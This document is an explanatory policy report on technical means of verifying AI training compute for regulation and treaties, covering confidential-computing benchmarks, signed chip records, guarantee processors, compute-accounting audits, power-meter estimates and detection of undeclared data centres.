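### What confidential computing costs

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares runs of the same work with and without the protection on a machine with eight of NVIDIA's newer B200 chips. Cai and colleagues had made a similar comparison on one H100.

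| Work | Chips | Throughput lost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, one request at a time | 1 H100 | 15% | Cai and colleagues |
| Llama 3 8B, 64 requests at a time | 1 H100 | 3% | Cai and colleagues |
| A 229-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model answering requests | 4 or 8 B200s | 1.5% to 3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Training models of about 40 billion parameters | 8 B200s | 10% to 13% | Asad and Grunseid |

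Protection slows the serving of customers only slightly because companies process many requests at once, though Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, found performance losses of 30% to 40% with badly configured software. It slows training more because the chips constantly exchange results, which the hardware has to encrypt. A slowdown of 10% to 13% would have added roughly $6 million to $8 million to the $62 million cost of the Llama 3.1 405B run. That slowdown is far smaller than the fivefold one from Gensyn's repeatable training. But Asad and Grunseid measured only traffic within one machine, and a run on thousands of chips also has to protect the traffic between machines.

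### Adding signed records up to a compute total

A regulator might want a signed statement that a training run used under 10^26 FLOP. Suppose each chip could sign a record of how many operations it performed, the dates it ran, and which checkpoints it started from and helped produce. A trusted program could check the signatures, add up the operations, including those used to train any earlier model the run started from, and sign a statement of only whether the total was under 10^26 FLOP. The developer would not have to reveal the exact total, the data or the model's design.

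Suppose a run uses 20,000 H100s for 90 days at 40% utilisation. Each chip signs a record of about 3.1×10^21 FLOP, and the total is 6.2×10^25, safely under the limit. The records have to count operations, because if they showed only that the chips had been switched on, the verifier would have to assume that they ran at peak speed throughout, which gives 1.5×10^26.

If one chip doesn't report, the signatures on the other records are still valid, but the set of records is incomplete. The sum then proves only that the run used at least 6.2×10^25 FLOP, not that it used less than 10^26. A verifier who knows about the missing chip can correct for it by assuming that it worked on the run at peak speed for all 90 days, which adds less than 0.01% of the limit. In this example the total would stay under 10^26 with as many as 5,000 missing chips, or half as many if they could have used 8-bit arithmetic.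 A verifier who doesn't know how many chips exist can't make this correction, so showing that the run stayed under the limit also requires a separate account of all the developer's chips.

The H100 already has performance counters that track its operations. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers adapting them the cheapest option but also the weakest, because they were designed for debugging and firmware can access them. NVIDIA also disables these counters when confidential computing is on, because they could leak information about the protected work. A chip in that mode can therefore sign a record of its software but can't provide an operation count. To provide one, NVIDIA would have to make a protected counter that reports only totals, perhaps once a day.

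### Signed test results

A signed link between a model and a test result is closer to practical use. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype for a developer and an auditor who don't trust each other. The developer loads an encrypted model into a protected part of a server, and the auditor loads an encrypted test. The server runs the test and signs the result together with hashes of the model and the test. Neither side sees the other's files. Later, an answer sent to a customer can come with a signed statement that the model that produced it has the same hash as the tested one.

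The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B on three benchmarks, with 500 prompts each. It used Amazon's protected servers, which had no GPU, so it produced only 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, 48 times the GPU's $0.12, mostly because the model ran on a CPU. Schnabl and colleagues ruled out larger models partly because confidential computing did not yet work across several GPUs. Asad and Grunseid's tests on eight B200 GPUs show that it now does, with a small fraction of the prototype's overhead.

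Such a system would have helped with Llama 4. If LMArena had published a signed hash of the model that scored 1417, anyone who downloaded Maverick could have seen that its hash was different. The signed hash wouldn't have stopped Meta from customising the model for the voters and then releasing that version. A signed result also doesn't show that the test was good, or that the developer hadn't trained the model to do well on it.

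### Guarantee processors in sealed enclosures

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a report commissioned by the British government research funding agency ARIA, proposes hardware that could also sign a record of training compute. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second, simpler processor, the "guarantee processor". Everything the chip sends or receives would pass through this processor, which could count operations, encrypt data and sign statements. If sensors detected someone opening the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could also destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

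The devices would authenticate their messages to each other, so they could add up the compute used in a run across thousands of chips. Signed records could also help detect silent chips by showing that a device had received training results from hardware outside the system. Owners could use the devices only to prove claims, or governments could require the devices to enforce rules, for example by refusing to continue a run past a compute limit without a licence. Enforcement gives a great deal of power to whoever writes the rules, so Petrie and colleagues suggest that several major states should have to approve every change.

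The proposal is still a design. Ansari reviews estimates that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering and another four years to deploy it widely. If they started in 2026, metering would be widespread between about 2031 and 2034. Alternatively, 10,000 tiny security circuits could be scattered across each chip, using less than 1% of an H100's transistors. This would avoid a single point of failure, but the circuits would have no sealed enclosure. Petrie and colleagues expect early versions to make do with modified network cards, locks, seals and cameras.

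Most progress in 2026 was in confidential computing. Even there, *AI Security Priorities* (2026) finds a substantial gap between demonstrations and production systems, no common standard for checking different makers' attestations, and little work on protecting training.

US legislation has concentrated on where chips are. The Chip Security Act, introduced in 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location. That could expose smuggling, but no one can learn anything about a model from the location of the chip training it. Petrie and colleagues had hoped that US export rules from January 2025, which set security requirements for some foreign data centres, would create demand for better hardware. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind those rules.

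### When the owner holds the hardware

Confidential computing normally protects a customer from a cloud company that has little reason to take its machines apart. A regulator would use it against the machines' owner, which has the chips in its building for years and may have billions of dollars at stake. In 2025, researchers showed that people with physical access to servers could break protections of this kind.

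Intel and AMD, which make the main processors, replied that their products were not meant to resist such physical attacks. NVIDIA similarly leaves the H100's memory unencrypted because it considers the memory safe from "everyday physical attack tools". That standard is reasonable for protecting medical records in a guarded data centre, but too low for checking a company or government that can hire its own chip engineers.

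The damage from stolen keys depends on which claim is being checked. A dishonest provider with the keys from a single server might sign statements that every customer's answer came from the approved model. Understating a training run is harder if every known chip has to report, because each stolen chip key lets the developer falsify only that chip's report. The developer would have to compromise around 10,000 chips without anyone noticing to hide half of a 20,000-chip run.

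Ansari argues that the hardware therefore only has to show whether someone has opened it, as International Atomic Energy Agency seals do on nuclear equipment, rather than be impossible to open. Inspectors could then check a random sample of chips. If the developer had tampered with 1% of its chips, inspectors who checked 300 would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of these, assuming that tampering always leaves a mark. The manufacturer can also revoke the certificates of compromised chips, but only after someone discovers the problem.

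Another remedy is to repeat an audit on hardware from several makers, so that faking the result would require breaking every system. But Schnabl and colleagues point out that the model and the test would then be on every system, and a thief would need to break only one to steal them.

### Trusting the manufacturer and its government

NVIDIA issues the certificates and decides which software counts as genuine. According to its *Architecture Overview*, NVIDIA also hosts the reference hashes and runs the main service that checks reports against them. Intel offers a combined check of its own processors and NVIDIA's chips, but Intel's service sends the NVIDIA part to NVIDIA's service and fails if that service is down. A verifier can instead check reports locally, but it may miss a recent revocation and would still depend on NVIDIA's certificates.

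A manufacturer that wanted to cheat, or whose government ordered it to, could certify a fake chip or approve altered software. The European Commission may find this risk acceptable, since NVIDIA would gain little from helping a customer hide a training run and could lose a lot of business. Attestation is much weaker evidence when the developer makes its own chips. Google trains its Gemini models on chips it designs, so a certificate from Google would be another statement by the company being checked.

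The problem is worse between rival governments. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. NVIDIA denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches. A Chinese government that suspects backdoors is unlikely to accept a treaty that relies on NVIDIA's keys, and the United States would be just as wary of Huawei's.

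Petrie and colleagues would publish the whole design, let each side monitor the factories, and have experts take apart a sample of finished devices to check that they match it. Comparing a modern AI chip with its published design is a research problem. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper mostly by RAND researchers, list it among the challenges that governments would have to solve first, and warn that states could probably get around on-chip checks until there is substantial progress. They also describe separate devices, not yet built, that would tap the cables between chips and compare the traffic with the declared work. Two rivals could design such a device together and fit it to chips they already own, without having to trust the chipmaker.

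## Accounting for every chip-hour

Monitoring devices on the cables between chips could confirm that a cluster did the work its owner declared. The owner might still have a hidden second cluster, or run a secret job on chips it reports as idle. To rule out an undeclared run, a verifier has to account for all of a developer's chips all of the time, which researchers call compute accounting. In November 2026, Dean and Larsen proposed in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that AI companies publish such an account about every two weeks, and argued that auditors could keep the error to about 6%.

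### The sum that has to balance

A cluster supplies a fixed number of chip-hours in a given period, so

chips × hours = declared work + idle time + unaccounted chip-hours.

Suppose a developer has 100,000 H100s, which supply 216 million chip-hours in 90 days. A training run of 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation takes about 70 million chip-hours. If the verifier can confirm how the chips spent 68% of their time, the remaining 32% is too little for such a run, so the verifier can rule one out without guessing how the developer might have hidden it.

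If 6% of the cluster's time were unaccounted for, the missing 13 million chip-hours would be enough for about 1.8×10^25 FLOP. This is less than a fifth of 10^26 but almost twice the European threshold. To rule out a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP on this cluster, the verifier would have to reduce the unaccounted share to about 3%.

These calculations assume that the hidden run is no more efficient than an ordinary one. At 60% utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic, the same 6% could supply 5.5×10^25 FLOP. A developer could also spread the run over several reporting periods. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, 6% of this cluster would supply 10^26 FLOP in 16 months, so the verifier has to keep a running total across periods.

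If a fixed percentage of chip-hours goes unaccounted for, a larger company can also hide more training. Anthropic's computing bill is growing fourfold a year, according to Josh You of Epoch AI. At $2 an hour, the nearly $10 billion it spent in the third quarter of 2026 would buy almost 5 billion H100 hours, and 6% of those would be enough for four training runs of 10^26 FLOP each.

### Three designs for a treaty

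In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit proposes that each chip's firmware occasionally save a snapshot of the model parameters in its memory. Inspectors would later examine a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to match every snapshot to a training transcript that could have produced it. A snapshot without a matching transcript would reveal an undeclared training run.

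The sample of chips can be small if the forbidden run is large. On the example cluster, a hidden run of 10^26 FLOP would need about a third of the chips for all 90 days, so eight randomly chosen chips would include at least one used for the run 96% of the time. Spreading the run over a third of every chip's time wouldn't help the developer hide it, as long as the developer couldn't predict when the chips would take their snapshots.

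Shavit's system also needs a register of chips, because an owner could otherwise show inspectors only some of them. Shavit acknowledged that companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features, and that governments might not be able to find them all. The system can't reliably detect training runs small enough to be done on those chips alone.

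Baker and colleagues divide the search for undeclared work into accounting for the use of known data centres and checking that there are no hidden ones. They propose six layers of verification. The three technical layers are security features in the chips, taps on the network, and sensors such as power meters. The other three, which depend on people, are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Each complete layer should be able to verify compliance without the others, so a cheat would have to defeat all six.

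Compute accounting belongs mainly to the sensor layer. A trusted cluster repeats parts of the declared work to check that the records are accurate, and the verifier then compares the declared total with the total estimated from the sensor readings. Baker and colleagues list unsolved problems, including how to recognise code written to fool a partial repeat and how to calculate the best utilisation a given job could have achieved. Without the second, a developer could declare a slow, wasteful job and use the spare capacity for something else.

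*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) places more emphasis on access for inspectors. If governments let them in, inspectors could immediately start counting chips and installing cameras to make sure that none leave. Scher and Thiergart expect that one version of Petrie and colleagues' guarantee processors could go from design to testing in under two years, and that owners could fit it to existing chips.

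| Proposal | When it could start | Cooperation it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Shavit (2023) | After researchers solve several open problems; no date given | Logging firmware, stored transcripts, inspections and a chip register |
| Baker and colleagues (2025) | Whistleblower programmes and interviews fairly soon; technical layers after substantial research | Access to staff for some layers, and devices in or next to the chips for others |
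| Scher and Thiergart (2024) | Physical inspections at once; most other methods after years of research | Entry to data centres, and for some methods temporary access to code |

Scher and Thiergart also suggest a way to avoid reading the logs. Inspectors could limit the connections between groups of, for example, 128 chips, so that each group can serve customers but can't exchange enough data with the others to train a large model. Suppose a group generates 128,000 tokens a second. At 4 bytes per token, sending them takes about half a megabyte per second. The corrections for one training step of a 405-billion-parameter model come to 810 gigabytes in a 16-bit format, and sending them at that speed would take 18 days. This leaves a large margin, but newer methods of training across distant sites reduce it by compressing the corrections and sending them less often. Inspectors would also have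 to check that nobody had added cables between the groups.

### What companies would log

Dean and Larsen, by contrast, want AI companies to slow down by moving chips from research that makes models more capable to other uses. Outsiders would need evidence that a company had done this. Dean and Larsen's "capabilities" category includes training, experiments, data preparation, and any safety work that also makes models more capable.

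Under the proposal, each company keeps a database of every job on its chips.

| Type of job | Main entries in the log |
|---|---|
| Research and development | Owner, code, datasets, the jobs and AI agents it started, and the agent that started it |
| Answering customers | Customer's key, model, number of tokens, text, and whether the company trains on the results |
| Running models for staff | Staff member's key, model, number of tokens, text, and any research jobs launched |
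| Monitoring | Owner, model, number of tokens, text, and the jobs being monitored |

Every entry also gives the chip type, the time and the chip-hours. For customers whose agreements say the company keeps none of their text, the log gives only the number of tokens. The company converts different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents. It then sorts the jobs, partly by AI and partly by hand, and estimates how long chips were idle.

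Casper and colleagues have to decide which experiments belong to which model. A full log avoids this problem when the aim is to find a hidden run, because every chip-hour has to appear somewhere. The problem returns when the company separates capabilities research from other research. Dean and Larsen admit that they have no crisp definition and that many cases are borderline.

They give an example of a disclosure before and after a slowdown. The last column shows the slower allocation applied to the cluster of 100,000 H100s.

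| Use | Before | After | Chip-hours in 90 days, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% | 41 million |
| Customer answers that feed into training | 2% | 1% | 2 million |
| Other customer answers | 19% | 51% | 110 million |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% | 24 million |
| Other research | 4% | 11% | 24 million |
| Idle | 7% | 7% | 15 million |

Idle time deserves as much scrutiny as research. If the 15 million "idle" chip-hours were actually spent on a training run at 40% utilisation, that run would have used 2.2×10^25 FLOP, which is more than the 6% error allows.

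### How auditors could test the log

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) divides the audit into two checks. Auditors have to confirm that the chips they can see did what the company claims, and that the company isn't using any others. Lifland argues that hidden chips could defeat almost any rule, even one that doesn't mention compute. For example, a company could promise to monitor its AI agents but run unmonitored ones on chips the auditors don't know about.

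For the visible chips, auditors can check the log entries against each other. Suppose a company logs a million H100 hours for answering customers with a model that has 450 billion active parameters. At two operations per parameter per token and 40% utilisation, each chip can process about 1.6 million tokens an hour, so the log should show around 1.6 trillion tokens. If it shows half as many, either the chips ran at 20% utilisation or half the hours went to something else. Low utilisation is common when a model writes long answers, so auditors would need the server's speed records to tell which explanation is right.

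Auditors can also start with the biggest jobs, as AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* recommends for inspectors under an international agreement. A developer might respond by splitting a large run into many small jobs, but Seferis and Fist conclude in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that cloud companies could probably detect this. The links between jobs in Dean and Larsen's log would also help, since each later piece of the run has to start from parameters that an earlier piece produced.

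Each disclosure would describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects from the "other research" category, with larger projects more likely to be picked. If 10% of the compute in that category really went to capabilities research, 30 draws would include at least one such project 96% of the time. At 2%, the chance falls to 45%. The check only works if reviewers can recognise a mislabelled project from its description, and it doesn't test the much larger customer category.

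Customer traffic is the best place to hide computation after a slowdown because it takes up half the cluster. On the chips, generating answers for reinforcement learning looks much like serving customers. A company could generate the answers under an invented customer's key and train on them elsewhere. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests a partial remedy: recomputing the model's outputs so that almost no unexplained data can leave the cluster.

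Dean and Larsen think the basic scheme would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown. The 6% error is their forecast of what auditing could achieve, with additional measures, against a company that wants to cheat. A trial at one company would be much better evidence. On the AI Futures Project's blog, Larsen and Dean (2026) wrote that they had published quickly and were "not very confident in any given detail".

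The same post suggests capping capabilities research at 15% of compute. If the 6% error were all in the company's favour, the true share could be 21%, which is 40% more than the cap allows. The slowdown would be weaker but still worthwhile, since the example company's share started at 66%.

Dean and Larsen want companies to make their disclosures in documents where false statements carry penalties, at first the safety frameworks that California requires and later financial filings. Companies would list the discrepancies that auditors couldn't resolve and state that they aren't using outside compute or mislabelling capabilities research, the two evasions that worry Dean and Larsen most. A chief executive who has to sign such a statement has a reason to check it first. Requiring the signature is a weaker safeguard against staff who deceive the chief executive.

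### Anthropic's published figures

Anthropic has already published part of such an account. In September 2026, its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed compute allocation as one of three things the public should be able to track. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), the company estimated that from 13 to 20 July, safety work took about 6% of the compute for AI research and development, and AI-led research took about 12%.

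These are shares of research compute, so they can't be converted into chip-hours without the total. They also cover only eight days, and a company that planned to publish a snapshot could choose a favourable week. Regular reports on fixed dates would prevent that.

The safety share is close to that in Dean and Larsen's example before the slowdown, where other research uses 4% of all compute and about 6% of research compute. An audit error of 6% of all compute would be larger than the entire share for other research. Auditors could therefore confirm a big shift away from capabilities research, but they couldn't tell whether a company had doubled its safety work or relabelled some jobs.

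Anthropic plans to have its embedded outside evaluators monitor these figures. This would check the figures for chips in the company's records, but finding any other chips would take evidence from suppliers, landlords and power companies.

### Estimating compute from power draw

A power meter doesn't depend on the developer's log. An H100 that draws 700 watts and runs at 40% utilisation performs about 570 billion operations per joule, so a run of 10^26 FLOP uses about 49 gigawatt-hours in the chips alone. A meter can also expose a false claim that chips were idle, because idle chips draw far less power.

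In 2026, a researcher tested how accurately power readings reveal training compute, using two linked NVIDIA V100s, a chip from 2017. The test covered 88 workloads that imitated language-model training, with different model widths, depths and text lengths. The researcher fitted an estimator to two thirds of the workloads and tested it on the rest, repeating this with 200 random splits. The simplest version was

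FLOP ≈ (energy used − energy for idling and overhead) / energy per operation.

The formula had a median error of 12.9%. Adding data on memory use and on traffic between the chips made it slightly less accurate. A small neural network that used all the signals reduced the median error to 10.4%. Deliberate evasion raised the error to about 25%, and the largest under-report was 41%.

A 41% under-report would make a run of 1.7×10^26 FLOP look like one of 10^26. To catch every run above 10^26, a regulator would have to investigate any reading above 5.9×10^25, and someone may still find a way to hide more.

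The relationship between energy and operations should hold on large clusters, but the 10.4% figure may not. All the workloads used 16-bit arithmetic. An 8-bit operation takes less energy, so an estimator fitted to 16-bit work could substantially undercount the operations in an 8-bit run. The readings came from the chips' own sensors, which a dishonest owner might tamper with, and an outside meter would also measure the energy used by fans, processors and network equipment. Large runs lose time as thousands of chips wait for each other, which changes the energy used per operation. If every chip is doing the same job, any error in the estimate for that job applies to all of them, so using more chips doesn't average it away.

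Meters may be better at telling which kind of work a chip is doing. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clipped a current sensor around one GPU's power supply line and recorded 23.4 hours of idling, training and answering prompts. Software learned the current patterns of the two permitted activities, idling and answering prompts, and flagged anything that didn't match. It flagged at least 99.9% of the short time windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. When training alternated with permitted work, the software detected all 188 training episodes, usually within about three seconds.

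The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. One alarm is too few to estimate the rate reliably, though, and a verifier could ignore isolated alarms because a large training run should set off thousands of monitors at once.

A more serious problem is that the operator supplies the recording of permitted work. If the recording leaves out idling, the mistake is obvious, because the monitor raises an alarm almost constantly whenever the chip is idle. But an operator who secretly trains a model during the recording may cause the monitor to classify later training as normal and raise no alarm. Kimpson demonstrated both failures. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording. The test also treated all training as forbidden, so an agreement that allowed small runs would need another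 way to distinguish them from parts of a large one.

### Finding undeclared sites

This accounting starts from a list of known chips. A hidden 90-day training run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 32,500 H100s, or about 0.16% of the world's AI computing power, which Epoch AI puts at the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. Most chips aren't at the leading AI companies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's operating supply at the end of 2025.

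Scher and Thiergart would follow the chips instead of hunting for secret buildings. Few companies make advanced chips, so inspectors could count them at the factory and record each sale. They could then visit the declared sites and look for what is missing:

missing chips = chips made − chips scrapped − chips found.

The records have to be nearly complete. If 1% of the world's stock were missing from them, the missing chips would equal 200,000 H100s, enough for six hidden runs of 10^26 FLOP every 90 days. Chips sold before the register began are harder to trace. US officials and NVIDIA already disagree about whether DeepSeek had restricted H100s, and enforcing a treaty would require settling thousands of such questions.

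Satellite images can show new buildings, cooling equipment and power lines. The 32,500 chips would draw 23 megawatts, or perhaps 45 with the rest of the servers and the cooling. That much power is hard to hide at a new site in open country. But to avoid detection, a state could put the chips in an existing factory or spread them over ten towns. It could also stretch the run over a year, which would require only 8,000 chips drawing less than 6 megawatts. Baker and colleagues class satellite images as a supplement to their six layers because the method is less robust.

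Electricity records have the same weakness. A utility can notice an unexplained load that runs day and night, but a steel plant or a cryptocurrency mine may look similar, and a government hiding the site may own the utility. Satellites and power records are most useful for deciding where to send inspectors.

A secret project also needs people, and any of them might report it. If 200 employees know about an illegal run and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 87%. With 20 employees, it is 18%. Governments can choose staff for their loyalty and threaten their families, so the true chance of a report may be lower. Baker and colleagues say whistleblower programmes are simple and have precedents, but how well they work depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain.

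### When the forbidden run gets smaller

As training methods improve, legal thresholds become obsolete and verifiers have to find smaller amounts of compute. The table again assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, this time starting from 10^26 FLOP.

| Year | Compute needed | H100s needed for 90 days | Share of the example cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
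| Start | 1.0×10^26 | 32,500 | 32% |
| 1 | 3.3×10^25 | 10,800 | 11% |
| 2 | 1.1×10^25 | 3,600 | 3.6% |
| 3 | 3.7×10^24 | 1,200 | 1.2% |

An audit with a 6% error could rule out the run for about a year and a half, after which the run would fit within the error. The starting point may already be too high, since Anthropic reports that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP. Small data centres would also matter more. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with around 5,000 chips each could train a model together, so inspectors may have to watch even fairly small sites.

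Lifland therefore wants limits on research compute as well as on training runs. If a treaty delays only the runs, researchers keep finding better methods and save them up. Progress can jump when large runs resume, and another country could steal the methods in the meantime. Restricting experiments would slow the decline in the table and keep the audits useful for longer. But experiments are smaller than final runs and harder to classify, so the auditors would have a harder job.

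### What a treaty could use now

*Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, a 2026 survey by David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, concludes that the technical tools aren't ready. A treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let them reopen. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates that some of the quicker measures might take about a year to put in place.

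Data centres could at first reopen only to answer customers' queries. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, says that this is probably easier to verify than a limit on training compute, because any training would be a violation. A compute limit would allow some training, so auditors would have to measure each run and check that several permitted runs weren't parts of a larger one. Lui also warns against relying only on the easier option, which seems right because governments are unlikely to give up all training for long.

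### Secrecy and sovereignty

A complete log would be valuable to steal because it would reveal a company's research plans, its customers and the methods it thinks are worth testing. Dean and Larsen propose publishing only the totals and a few project descriptions, while an auditor sees the details. That may be enough within one country, but rival governments would need something like Shavit's trusted cluster. Scher and Thiergart call such shared computing infrastructure "a tall order".

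Counting chips and reading power meters reveals less, because inspectors don't need to see any code, though they would learn how much computing a country has and where. Chips that report their location remotely could give only a rough area, but an owner who extracted a chip's secret key could make it report a false location.

Governments may also refuse to let foreigners inspect sites that do military work. Shavit replies that countries have accepted such inspections when they got the same access in return. Under the START treaties, Russia let American inspectors make random checks of its missiles so that it could verify that the United States was keeping to the same limits. The comparison works better for counting chips than for checking what they run, because an inspector can count missiles without learning how their warheads are designed, whereas the files on an AI cluster may be the secret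 itself.

If a state refuses an inspection, the others can treat the refusal as a violation. Baker and colleagues note that governments do this with nuclear agreements. They also warn that verification can concentrate power and hold back innovation. Their safeguards include limiting verification to uses of thousands of chips for several months and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. The size limit protects universities and small companies today, but it will conflict with the need to find ever smaller runs.
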